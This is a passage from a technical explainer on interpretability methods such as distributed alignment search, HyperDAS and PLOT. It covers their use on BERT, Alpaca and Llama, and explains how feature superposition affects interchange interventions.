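The swap then blends the two inputs, setting each new coordinate to $M_i$ times the source's value plus $(1 - M_i)$ times the base's. The temperature $\beta$ controls how sharp the boundaries are. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and a temperature of 1, coordinate 2 gets a weight of 0.64 and coordinate 4 gets 0.26, so a small shift in a boundary changes the loss slightly. At a temperature of 0.1, coordinate 2's weight is above 0.999 and coordinate 4's is below 0.001. Training gradually lowers the temperature, and for the final test Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which restores an ordinary swap.

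Boundless DAS has to learn the full rotation because any coordinate might end up inside the boundaries. For Alpaca, a language model with 4,096 neurons in each hidden state, the rotation contains 16.8 million numbers. The loss is still only cross-entropy, so it doesn't favour the smallest subspace among several that work equally well. The method removes the need to search over subspace sizes, but researchers still have to search over sites. Wu and colleagues chose seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and a range of token positions in advance. They also required the variables in an algorithm to have subspaces of equal size.

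### Using a second network to choose token positions

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the search over sites with a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs configure another computation. The hypernetwork takes a description of the variable in words, such as "the country a city is in", and the hidden states from the base and the source. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it pairs the token "nna" with "Paris", and the swap takes place between those positions.

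The hypernetwork also produces a vector $v$ that selects the subspace. HyperDAS keeps one learned set of orthonormal axes and reflects it using the Householder transformation,

$$H = I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}$$

This is a reflection that reverses the direction of $v$ and leaves every vector at right angles to it unchanged. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the axes remain orthonormal. Different descriptions produce different reflections, so one hypernetwork can handle many variables. The researchers still chose the layer and the number of dimensions, settling on 128 out of 4,096.

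Researchers tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark about facts such as a scientist's field and birth year. If the base prompt is about Albert Einstein's field and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie, swapping the field should change the answer from physics to chemistry, while swapping the birth year should leave it unchanged. The score averages how often a swap changes the targeted fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. On the language model Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the entity's name. In a comparison on one attribute, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as DAS.

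Much of that gain seems to depend on reading and writing at different token positions. For three-token city names, HyperDAS usually took the value from the last token of the name in the source input and put it into the second-to-last token in the base input. If a network holds a variable at one site, that site should work for both reading and writing. A version of HyperDAS that encouraged using the same position for both scored 76.9, barely above DAS, and only 54.8 when a single hypernetwork covered every type of entity.

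Sun and colleagues recognised that a powerful search may put new information into a network instead of finding what is there. For example, the search could score well without isolating the targeted fact by making a real swap only when the base prompt asks about that fact. To block this shortcut, they hid the part of the base prompt that reveals what it asks. They also added a penalty that pushed the hypernetwork towards pairing tokens one to one. Without it, the hypernetwork paired one source token with most of the base's tokens, and the swaps no longer worked well when the test required one-to-one pairs.

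### Finding the site before the subspace

The most direct way to speed up DAS is to run it at fewer sites. PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) finds promising sites by comparing the effects of swaps. For each variable, Chang and colleagues record how swapping its value changes the algorithm's output over a set of pairs of inputs. For each candidate site, they record how swapping its activations changes the network's output. Each record is a list of numbers, and a site that holds a variable should have a list similar to the variable's.

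Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Here each variable has an equal amount to send out, and the penalty for sending some to a site grows with the distance between their lists. The plan with the smallest total penalty gives a weighted match between all the variables and all the sites at once. The standard version requires every site to receive an equal share, which works badly when most sites are irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, the standard version selected layer 6 for the position of the right option in all five runs, and swaps there were never correct. A relaxed version that can leave sites unmatched selected layer 17 or 19, where swapping the whole hidden state was correct on 69 to 78 per cent of pairs.

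Researchers can use the match in two ways. They can swap at the best-matched sites directly, with the number of sites and the strength of the swap tuned on separate pairs. This requires no gradient descent. The sites can be groups of neurons or groups of principal components, which are the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Alternatively, they can use the match only to choose a layer, and then train DAS there. Chang and colleagues compared both approaches with a full DAS search over all layers or time steps:

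| Task | Method | IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT alone | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| | Full DAS | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
| Adding four-bit numbers | PLOT alone | 93.6% | 20.4 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 99.1% | 15.2 seconds |
| | Full DAS | 99.1% | 54.7 seconds |
| Multiple choice (Gemma-2-2B) | PLOT alone | 86.1% | 67.5 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25.3 minutes |
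| | Full DAS | 89.6% | 509.6 minutes |

For the last two tasks, "PLOT alone" is the most accurate version in the main comparison. This version first chooses a layer or time step, then chooses groups of principal components within it.

PLOT saves time mainly by reducing the number of rotations to train. In the multiple-choice task, full DAS trained 520 rotations, one for each combination of two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes. PLOT chose one layer per variable, which reduced the number to 20. A researcher who already knew the right layers would save about as much without PLOT, so the speed-up from PLOT is smaller when the researcher knows more at the start.

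The multiple-choice averages also hide a large difference between the variables. PLOT alone scored 95.8 per cent on the letter, compared with 87.0 for full DAS. On the position, PLOT alone scored 76.4 per cent and full DAS 92.2, so learning a rotation was worth the extra time for that variable.

Optimal transport may not be essential. Chang and colleagues also scored each candidate group of neurons by its own IIA. This gave an average of 85.3 per cent in about 24 minutes, compared with 83.3 per cent in 49 minutes for optimal transport with the default way of recording effects. Another way of recording effects raised optimal transport to 86.2 per cent. Choosing the layer first made a bigger difference, since the default version reached only 59.6 per cent when it searched groups of neurons in all layers at once.

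## Which variables have been found this way in trained networks?

Researchers first used DAS to search small trained networks. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of ReLU neurons on hierarchical equality. The smallest had 16 neurons per layer, and each object was a random list of four numbers. The networks answered every test question correctly, even about objects not seen in training, so the remaining question was which algorithm they used.

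Geiger and colleagues ran DAS for the natural algorithm and the two alternatives. The table shows IIA in the 16-neuron network with the subspace size set to eight, alongside IIA for two localist alignments for the first layer. Guessing would score about 0.50, because half the pairs had the answer True.

| Variables sought | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over neurons, layer 1 | Learned rotation rounded to neurons, layer 1 |
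|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Left* and *Right* | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| *Left* only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In the first layer, DAS found separate subspaces for *Left* and *Right* but none for the identity of the first object. By the third layer it found neither relation. The network has probably combined the two relations into the answer by then, which leaves no separate *Left* to swap.

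The comparison with neurons is less decisive than it looks, because the search over neurons tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. For the last column, Geiger and colleagues rounded the learned rotation to an assignment of single neurons. This scored 0.73, so the search had missed better localist alignments. Their search needed about a second per alignment, so trying all 12,870 ways to assign eight of the 16 neurons to *Left* and the other eight to *Right* would have taken only a few hours. An untested localist alignment may score above 0.73, although it would have to score much higher to match DAS.

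### Looking inside a found subspace

Even a perfect IIA of 1.00 does not prove what a subspace holds. The subspace for *Left* might, for example, hold copies of the objects *w* and *x* instead. Swapping the whole subspace would then bring over both of the source's objects, later layers would compare them, and the output would be the same as if the experimenter had swapped *Left* itself.

Geiger and colleagues devised a follow-up test for this:

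1. Run DAS for the original variable and freeze the rotation that it finds.
2. Choose a simpler variable that the subspace might contain, such as the identity of *w*, and use an algorithm with that variable to label new pairs.
3. Learn a second rotation that acts only inside the subspace, and swap half of the subspace's dimensions.
4. Measure IIA for the simpler variable.

In the hierarchical equality network, the identity of *w* scored only 0.51 inside the subspace for *Left*, which is chance. This supports the conclusion that the network stores the relation and not the objects. So does the same study's finding that a single dimension was enough to reach 0.85 for *Left*, since it is hard to see how one number could record two objects that each consist of four numbers.

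Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT on a language task, with a different result. The task, MoNLI, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one word. A man who is talking to someone in a taxi is talking to someone in a car, because "taxi" entails "car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment. People who are not playing instruments are not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the algorithm reverses the answer.

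The researchers searched for both variables at the special token that BERT uses to classify its input. With 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 0.67 in layer 7, 1.00 in layer 9 and 0.86 in layer 11. Rounding the rotation to single neurons brought the score down to 0.51. (The paper also gives figures for a search over neurons, but they are identical to those for hierarchical equality in every column, which suggests a copying error.)

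When Geiger and colleagues split the entailment subspace, the identity of a single word scored up to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace, which had seemed to store an entailment relation, was instead a "data structure" holding the two words.

This is compatible with the original alignment. An algorithm may treat all word pairs with the same relation as one value if they have the same effect on the output, and an IIA of 1.00 is evidence that they do. But the algorithm also suggests that the network has computed the relation by layer 9, and if the subspace holds two separate words, the comparison must happen later. Calling a subspace "the entailment variable" is therefore safe as a description of what happens when all of it is swapped. Saying that the subspace holds the relation and no more detailed information is a much stronger claim.

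The same caution applies to the name "word identity". To keep every relation well defined, Geiger and colleagues chose each replacement word to be broader or narrower than the word it would be compared with. A subspace that encoded only how general each word is might pass such a test. Their appendix can also be read as saying that the source sentences contained the same pair of words the swap was meant to produce. If so, the source's own entailment relation would always give the right label, and a subspace that encoded only that relation would pass too. The negative result for equality does not depend on this detail, so it is the more secure of the two results, although failing to find a variable does not prove that it is absent.

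### Price checks in a language model

Later in 2023, Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a language model that, unlike BERT and the equality networks, had not been trained on the task under study. They gave Alpaca a price bracket and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was within the bracket. It was right 85 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that always give the right answer. The table shows the best IIA at any place they searched and the approximate IIA for a random rotation.

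| Algorithm | Variable to swap | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the amount is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the bracket | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The bracket itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms based on boundary checks beat their baselines by 0.36 or more, and the other two beat theirs by only 0.10 and 0.12. The algorithm with both boundaries contains the left-boundary algorithm's variable and adds another, so the two are not really alternatives. The left-boundary algorithm's score of 0.90 is higher than the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

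In the same search, IIA was high in layer 10 at a token just after the amount, fell over the next few tokens, and was high again in later layers at the last token. Wu and colleagues infer that the model completes the checks soon after reading the amount and later copies the results to the position where it produces its answer. Each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the hidden state, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

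If these subspaces hold general yes/no values, they should still work when the prompt changes. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the rotation fixed and tested it on new prompts:

- After training on the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49, the left-boundary alignment scored 0.94 on that bracket and 0.95 on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51.
- With irrelevant text in front of the instruction, the alignment for both boundaries scored 0.83.
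- With "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no", the same alignment also scored 0.83. The main losses were in the last few layers at the last token, where the model presumably turns the result into a particular word.

These tests are hard to pass by luck. When Wu and colleagues fitted an alignment to an untrained model, its score fell to zero on all of them. Changing the price bracket is a particularly informative test, because a subspace tied to particular prices should have failed when the limits moved.

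Wu and colleagues also tested the alignment on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, where it reached an IIA of 0.71. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. They compare 0.71 with the model's accuracy on these prompts, which is zero by construction, but this comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. In a yes/no task, a swap with no effect would leave the wrong answer in place and still match the algorithm's prediction whenever the swap should flip the output. The places with high IIA were largely the same as on ordinary prompts, with a correlation of 0.84, which is better evidence for their explanation.

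### Separating facts about one entity

In the price task, the search only had to find variables that the model was asked to compute in the prompt. A language model's hidden state for "Paris" also has to support answers about many facts that the prompt may never mention, such as the city's country, language, continent and time zone. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether one of these facts could be swapped without changing the others. Their benchmark, on which Sun and colleagues later tested HyperDAS, covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each.

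The overall score averages a cause score, for changing the target attribute as intended, and an isolation score, for leaving the others alone. Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues added a version, multi-task DAS, whose loss also penalises changes to other attributes:

$$L = L_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_{\text{isolation},\,j}$$

Here $m$ is the number of other attributes. They made the same change to a method that selects individual neurons, and compared eight ways of choosing what to swap in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. The table gives each method's overall score, as a percentage, at its best layer.

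| What the experimenter swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace found by a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

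For comparison, a swap that changes nothing, which the table leaves out, would score about 50, with nearly 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. On new entities, half of the methods did no better than this, and even ordinary DAS was only a few points above it. Multi-task DAS was clearly better, which suggests that part of the problem was the training objective. If the loss doesn't penalize a subspace for carrying the time zone along with the continent, gradient descent can leave both in. In the city experiments, swapping the continent subspace from ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time.

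Some attributes remained hard to separate. Neither version of DAS could isolate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble with the same pairs, and Huang and colleagues treat this as information about how the model organises its knowledge. But all five look for sets of neurons or linear subspaces, so the difficulty could come from a limitation they share. Later layers might also work out the language partly from the country. Changing the country would then change the language however cleanly the experimenter had isolated the country, and the mistake would be in the expected answer, which treats the two attributes as independent.

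The results also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, the isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, while the cause score was already fairly high in layer 8. A search in layer 8 would have found the country, but mixed with other facts about the city.

### Learned directions, ready-made features and neurons

The sparse autoencoder in this comparison is a small network that converts a hidden state into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them. Unlike DAS, it learns from ordinary text without being given any algorithm or variable. A researcher can then search the list for features that match the variable of interest. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders that turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features.

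Two details of Huang and colleagues' set-up may have hurt the autoencoders' performance. The autoencoders never rebuild the hidden state exactly, so each swap introduces some error. Huang and colleagues also chose the features for each attribute with a linear classifier, which finds features that predict the attribute but that the model may not use. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, has a version of RAVEL that avoids the second problem by training a mask to choose which features to swap.

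The broadest comparison is the 2025 benchmark MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues used fixed pairs of inputs so that every method was tested on the same swaps. Their tasks included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right person's name. They kept part of the test data private, including, for the name task, names that researchers could not have trained on. DAS was the best overall at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

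Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field. Comparing DAS with sparse autoencoders needs some care, though, because they start from different information. DAS learns its directions from the algorithm's labels, so it can fit them to the variable the benchmark tests, whereas an autoencoder learns its features before anyone names a variable. MIB is good evidence that DAS is the better choice for a researcher who already has an algorithm to test. A researcher who has no hypothesis yet cannot run DAS, but may still get ideas from the autoencoder's features.

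### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows what DAS can establish and where other methods are needed. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?", as well as questions about weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums.

Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January. This suggests that a model might work out six months after August by starting at August on the circle and moving six steps to February. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and only then convert 14 into February.

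The model always named the right month when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 55 per cent when the sum was higher and the answer wrapped round past December. This was a first hint that the model might not be moving round a circle, since that should be equally easy everywhere.

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS at the last token of the prompt, at every layer and for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, if the base prompt is "two months after April" and the source prompt is "six months after October", swapping in the source's starting month should make the model answer "December", two months after October. They trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and tested on another 512. Layer 18 stood out in all four tasks, and the table gives its results on the test pairs.

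| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The MLP is the part of each layer that processes the tokens one at a time. Just before the MLP in layer 18, a subspace of eight dimensions, out of 4,096, was enough to swap the starting month. IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points just after that MLP, and the answer became available there, which is strong evidence that the MLP combines the two inputs. For ordinary addition, DAS found the sum but never separated the two numbers as cleanly.

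This still doesn't show whether the network uses the circle or the sum. An algorithm that moves round a circle and one that adds 6 to 8 both end with February, so swapping the answer between month prompts gives the same labels under both. The DAS scores alone would have fitted the natural guess quite well.

To tell the two algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues moved activations from one task to another. If the model computes 14 on the way to February, then moving activations from the August prompt into an ordinary addition prompt should make it print 14. At layer 18 this worked more than 60 per cent of the time, counting "echo" cases in which the model printed 114 instead. It never printed a month. Prompts with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers.

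The model often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. The swap revealed the right sum for 63 per cent of the month prompts the model got wrong. In the reverse direction, moving a result such as 14 from an ordinary sum into a month prompt usually produced the corresponding month, about as often as the model answers month questions correctly.

These swaps show that the hidden state holds something more detailed than the month. They do not show that the month subspace alone contains the whole sum, because the researchers combined the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks. As with entailment in BERT, the variable that DAS found could reasonably be called "the answer", but that name did not describe well what the network had computed.

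**The shape of the numbers.** The researchers then looked for the circle directly. They could recover a circle of months at the token for the starting month, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. What they found in layer 18 were several circles with other periods. A probe for period $T$ tries to read two quantities from the hidden state for a sum $n$:

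$$\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

Together these give a position on a clock face with $T$ hours. For the sum 14, the clock with period 2 shows only that the number is even, and the clock with period 10 shows that its last digit is 4. The periods that stood out were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base 10 rather than a 12-month year.

Feucht and colleagues trained the probes only on ordinary sums, but the same circles appeared for months, weekdays and hours. To check that the model uses the circles, they moved the hidden state to the position for a different sum and looked at the answer. For "four months after March", whose sum is 7, moving it to the position for 6 should give June. This worked on average across all the tasks, but only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, and it largely failed on some prompts. They accept that these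 directions may not control the later computation by themselves. An intervention this large also moves the hidden state well away from anything the model normally produces, so it is weaker evidence than a swap.

**The neurons that do the adding.** Finally, they used the DAS subspaces to find the neurons responsible. Each neuron in the MLP adds to the hidden state along a fixed direction, $d$. With $R$ as the matrix of the answer subspace's axes, the share of this direction's length that lies inside the subspace is

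$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^\top d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

For ordinary addition, 28 neurons (about 0.2 per cent of the MLP's neurons) scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Every neuron that passed the threshold for another task was among the same 28, except for one extra neuron for hours. The next table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set either these neurons or all the others in the layer 18 MLP to zero. For the three cyclic tasks, it covers additions of up to one full cycle.

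| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons left on | The 28 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

The neurons fall into groups that match the clocks. For example, two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two made the model favour neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. In the larger groups, each neuron pushes in its own direction and the pushes add up to roughly the right angle, so no single neuron gives the position on the clock. The variable is therefore distributed, but the neurons that write it are few enough to examine one by one.

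How the model numbers weekdays is less clear. Swaps from weekday prompts into ordinary sums gave numbers consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5, while the clock interventions worked best with Saturday as 0. Switching off the 28 neurons shows that the model relies on them for weekdays too, but Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how it numbers the days. They also leave open how later layers turn 14 into February, the step where the model makes most of its mistakes.

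## Can several variables share the same neurons without being confused?

Two variables can use all the same neurons and still be easy to change separately if their directions are at right angles, as in the conjunction network. They get confused when their directions aren't at right angles, because moving the hidden state along one then also changes the value read along the other.

### The limit of right angles

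Four neurons can hold four variables, each spread over all four neurons. For example:

- *A* lies along (½, ½, ½, ½);
- *B* lies along (½, ½, −½, −½);
- *C* lies along (½, −½, ½, −½);
- *D* lies along (½, −½, −½, ½).

Raising *A* by 2 adds 1 to every neuron. The coordinate for *B* is half the sum of the first two neurons minus half the sum of the last two, so the additions cancel and *B* doesn't change. *C* and *D* don't change either, for the same reason.

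A hidden state with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ variables in orthogonal subspaces, because it has at most $d$ orthogonal directions. Using non-orthogonal axes would not raise this limit, since an alignment must still give each variable at least one of the $d$ coordinates. The limit is lower when variables need subspaces with more than one dimension. For example, Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions would hold only 10 to 20 variables as large as those Wu and colleagues found for its price checks.

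An algorithm for a single task rarely has enough variables to approach this limit. But a language model may have to represent far more than 4,096 properties of text, only a few of which matter in any one sentence.

### Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network could store more features, or properties, than it has dimensions. They assume that each feature has a fixed direction, and that the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. In a space with $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly at right angles, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a network uses these overlapping directions to store more than $d$ features. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also produces a reading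 on the directions that overlap its own.

To see whether training would produce superposition, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data with a known list of features $x$. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

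Each column of $W$ is a feature's direction, and $W^\top h$ measures the hidden state along each direction. Training reduced the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important.

When features were dense, a network with five features and two hidden dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. In a comparable experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

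*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains the role of sparsity using two features stored in one dimension. The hidden state is $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the network reads the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, $h$ is 1, so the first feature reads as 1 and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. This fails only when both features are active, because then $h$ is 0 and both seem absent.

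Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an error of $p$. When $p$ is 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but when $p$ is 0.5, the errors are equal. The ReLU is also essential because a linear readout can't explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

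**The shapes.** In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found the features in small geometric groups, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They measured each feature's share of a dimension as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat w_i$ is the same direction scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension, and one in an equilateral triangle has two-thirds. Different groups often lay in orthogonal subspaces, so features interfered only within their own group. Elhage and colleagues warned that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to their toy model.

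Later work has found the same basic effect with different geometry. Shi and colleagues report that a model with a different training objective forms one large overlapping block instead of the small shapes that the ReLU network forms. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the independent artificial features with the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. The network had to record which of these words appeared in each passage. Under strong compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, words that occur together had similar directions. The months formed a circle, and "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". Because these two words often appear together, the interference usually improved the reconstruction.

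Elhage and colleagues had already found that networks represent correlated features in similar directions when there are too few dimensions to make them orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues show that this can be a major part of how features are arranged when the data has realistic correlations. Overlap is therefore not always small, accidental noise that a network has to filter out.

Measuring how much superposition a language model contains is harder, because researchers have no list of its true features to count. Neurons that respond to several features are not enough evidence of superposition, since the conjunction network has such neurons without it. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

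### Swapping a coordinate when directions overlap

Three features in a plane show what superposition does to an interchange intervention. Their directions have length one and lie at 0°, 120° and 240°:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.866), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the active features. We read a feature by measuring the hidden state along its direction. If only one feature is active, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU would turn into 0. If all three are active, their directions add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish this state from the one with no active features.

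Suppose only feature 2 is active in the base and only feature 1 is active in the source. We want to give the base the source's value of feature 1, so that both features are active. The table compares two ways of trying this.

| | Hidden state | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (feature 2) | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Source (feature 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
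| Base, with the source's coordinate along $w_1$ | (1, 0.866) | 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Base, with $w_1$ added | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Adding $w_1$ gives the hidden state that the network has when features 1 and 2 are active. Swapping the coordinate instead lowers the readout for feature 2 from 1 to 0.25.

The two operations differ because the coordinate along $w_1$ is $f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(f_2 + f_3)$, which depends on all three features rather than on feature 1 alone. In the base, feature 1 is 0 but the coordinate is −0.5, because feature 2 contributes −0.5. Changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 should raise the coordinate by 1, to 0.5. The swap instead raises it by 1.5, to the source's value of 1, which removes feature 2's contribution. The result is the state in which feature 1 has strength 1.5 and feature 2 has strength 1, which no ordinary input produces if features never exceed 1.

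The same calculation works for any number of features with directions of length one. Swapping the coordinate for feature $i$ gives

$$h_{\text{swap}} = h_{\text{correct}} + \varepsilon\, w_i, \qquad \varepsilon = \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,(f_j^{\,s} - f_j^{\,b})$$

where $f_j^{\,s}$ and $f_j^{\,b}$ are the values of feature $j$ in the source and the base. If the directions are orthogonal, every $w_i\cdot w_j$ is 0 and the swap is exact. In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The extra half-step along $w_1$ lowers the readout for feature 2 by a further 0.25, from the correct 0.5 to 0.25.

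Non-orthogonal axes could fix the problem if feature 3 never occurred, because $h_1 + 0.577\,h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activations, would then equal feature 1 exactly, whatever the value of feature 2. No such formula exists when all three features can occur. The orthogonal swap that DAS uses is wrong in both cases.

### When does overlap matter in practice?

The formula for $\varepsilon$ contains only differences between the source and the base, so a feature with the same value in both has no effect. If every prompt is in English and asks about a price, the features for English and for prices cancel. Swaps in a narrow task are therefore much safer than one might expect from the total number of features in the model. For the same reason, an alignment that works on closely matched prompts can fail when the source comes from a different kind of text.

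The error also depends on how large the overlaps are. Three directions in a plane overlap heavily, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 other features differ by 1 between the base and the source, their contributions partly cancel, and $\varepsilon$ is typically about 0.16. The swapped feature then ends up near 0.84 or 1.16 instead of 1, and the extra movement changes any other feature's readout by only about 0.002. Errors could be much larger for directions that training has made similar, such as those for "December" and "Christmas".

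Overlap between different variables can spoil an alignment, but features that never occur together may be values of a single variable, and overlap among those values is harmless. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network that represents rock, paper and scissors in one plane, and heads and tails along a line at right angles to it, so that five features fit in three dimensions. A player shows only one hand at a time, so the network never has to represent rock and paper together. Swapping the entire plane replaces one hand with another exactly and leaves the coin unchanged. DAS can make this swap if the researcher allows the variable two dimensions, but not if it has only one.

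Training may separate the features that a task needs at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were always active or inactive together. The directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between the sets. If language models arranged features this way, DAS could find orthogonal subspaces for one task's variables even though the model as a whole was in superposition. But Prieto and colleagues found that features that occur together can also end up aligned, which makes this less certain.

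Features are also easier to tell apart when few are active at once. Shi and colleagues review a bound on how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of up to $k$ active features to within a set error. The required width grows nearly as $k^2$, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. A layer can therefore represent a large number of features more easily than it can have many of them active at once.

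Finally, the later layers may filter out the interference. Suppose the next layer detects a feature when its readout is above 0.3. In the correct state for features 1 and 2, both readouts are 0.5, so the layer detects both. After the coordinate swap it detects only feature 1, so the intervention fails. With a threshold of 0.2 it would detect both, and the same flawed swap would count as a success in IIA. IIA can therefore be high even when variables overlap somewhat, as long as the later layers filter out the interference on the pairs the researcher tests.

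### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder avoids the limit of $d$ directions because its features form an overcomplete dictionary, meaning a list of more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. Write $u_j$ for a direction in the dictionary and $z_j$ for its weight in rebuilding the hidden state. To swap the features in a set $V$, an experimenter can compute

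$$h' = h_b + \sum_{j\in V}(z_j^{\,s} - z_j^{\,b})\,u_j$$

This operation adds the change in each feature, as in the last row of the three-feature table. If the dictionary contains the directions the network uses and the weights are right, the edit is correct even when the directions overlap. This is the best argument for using dictionaries instead of orthogonal subspaces. The same dictionary can also be used for many tasks.

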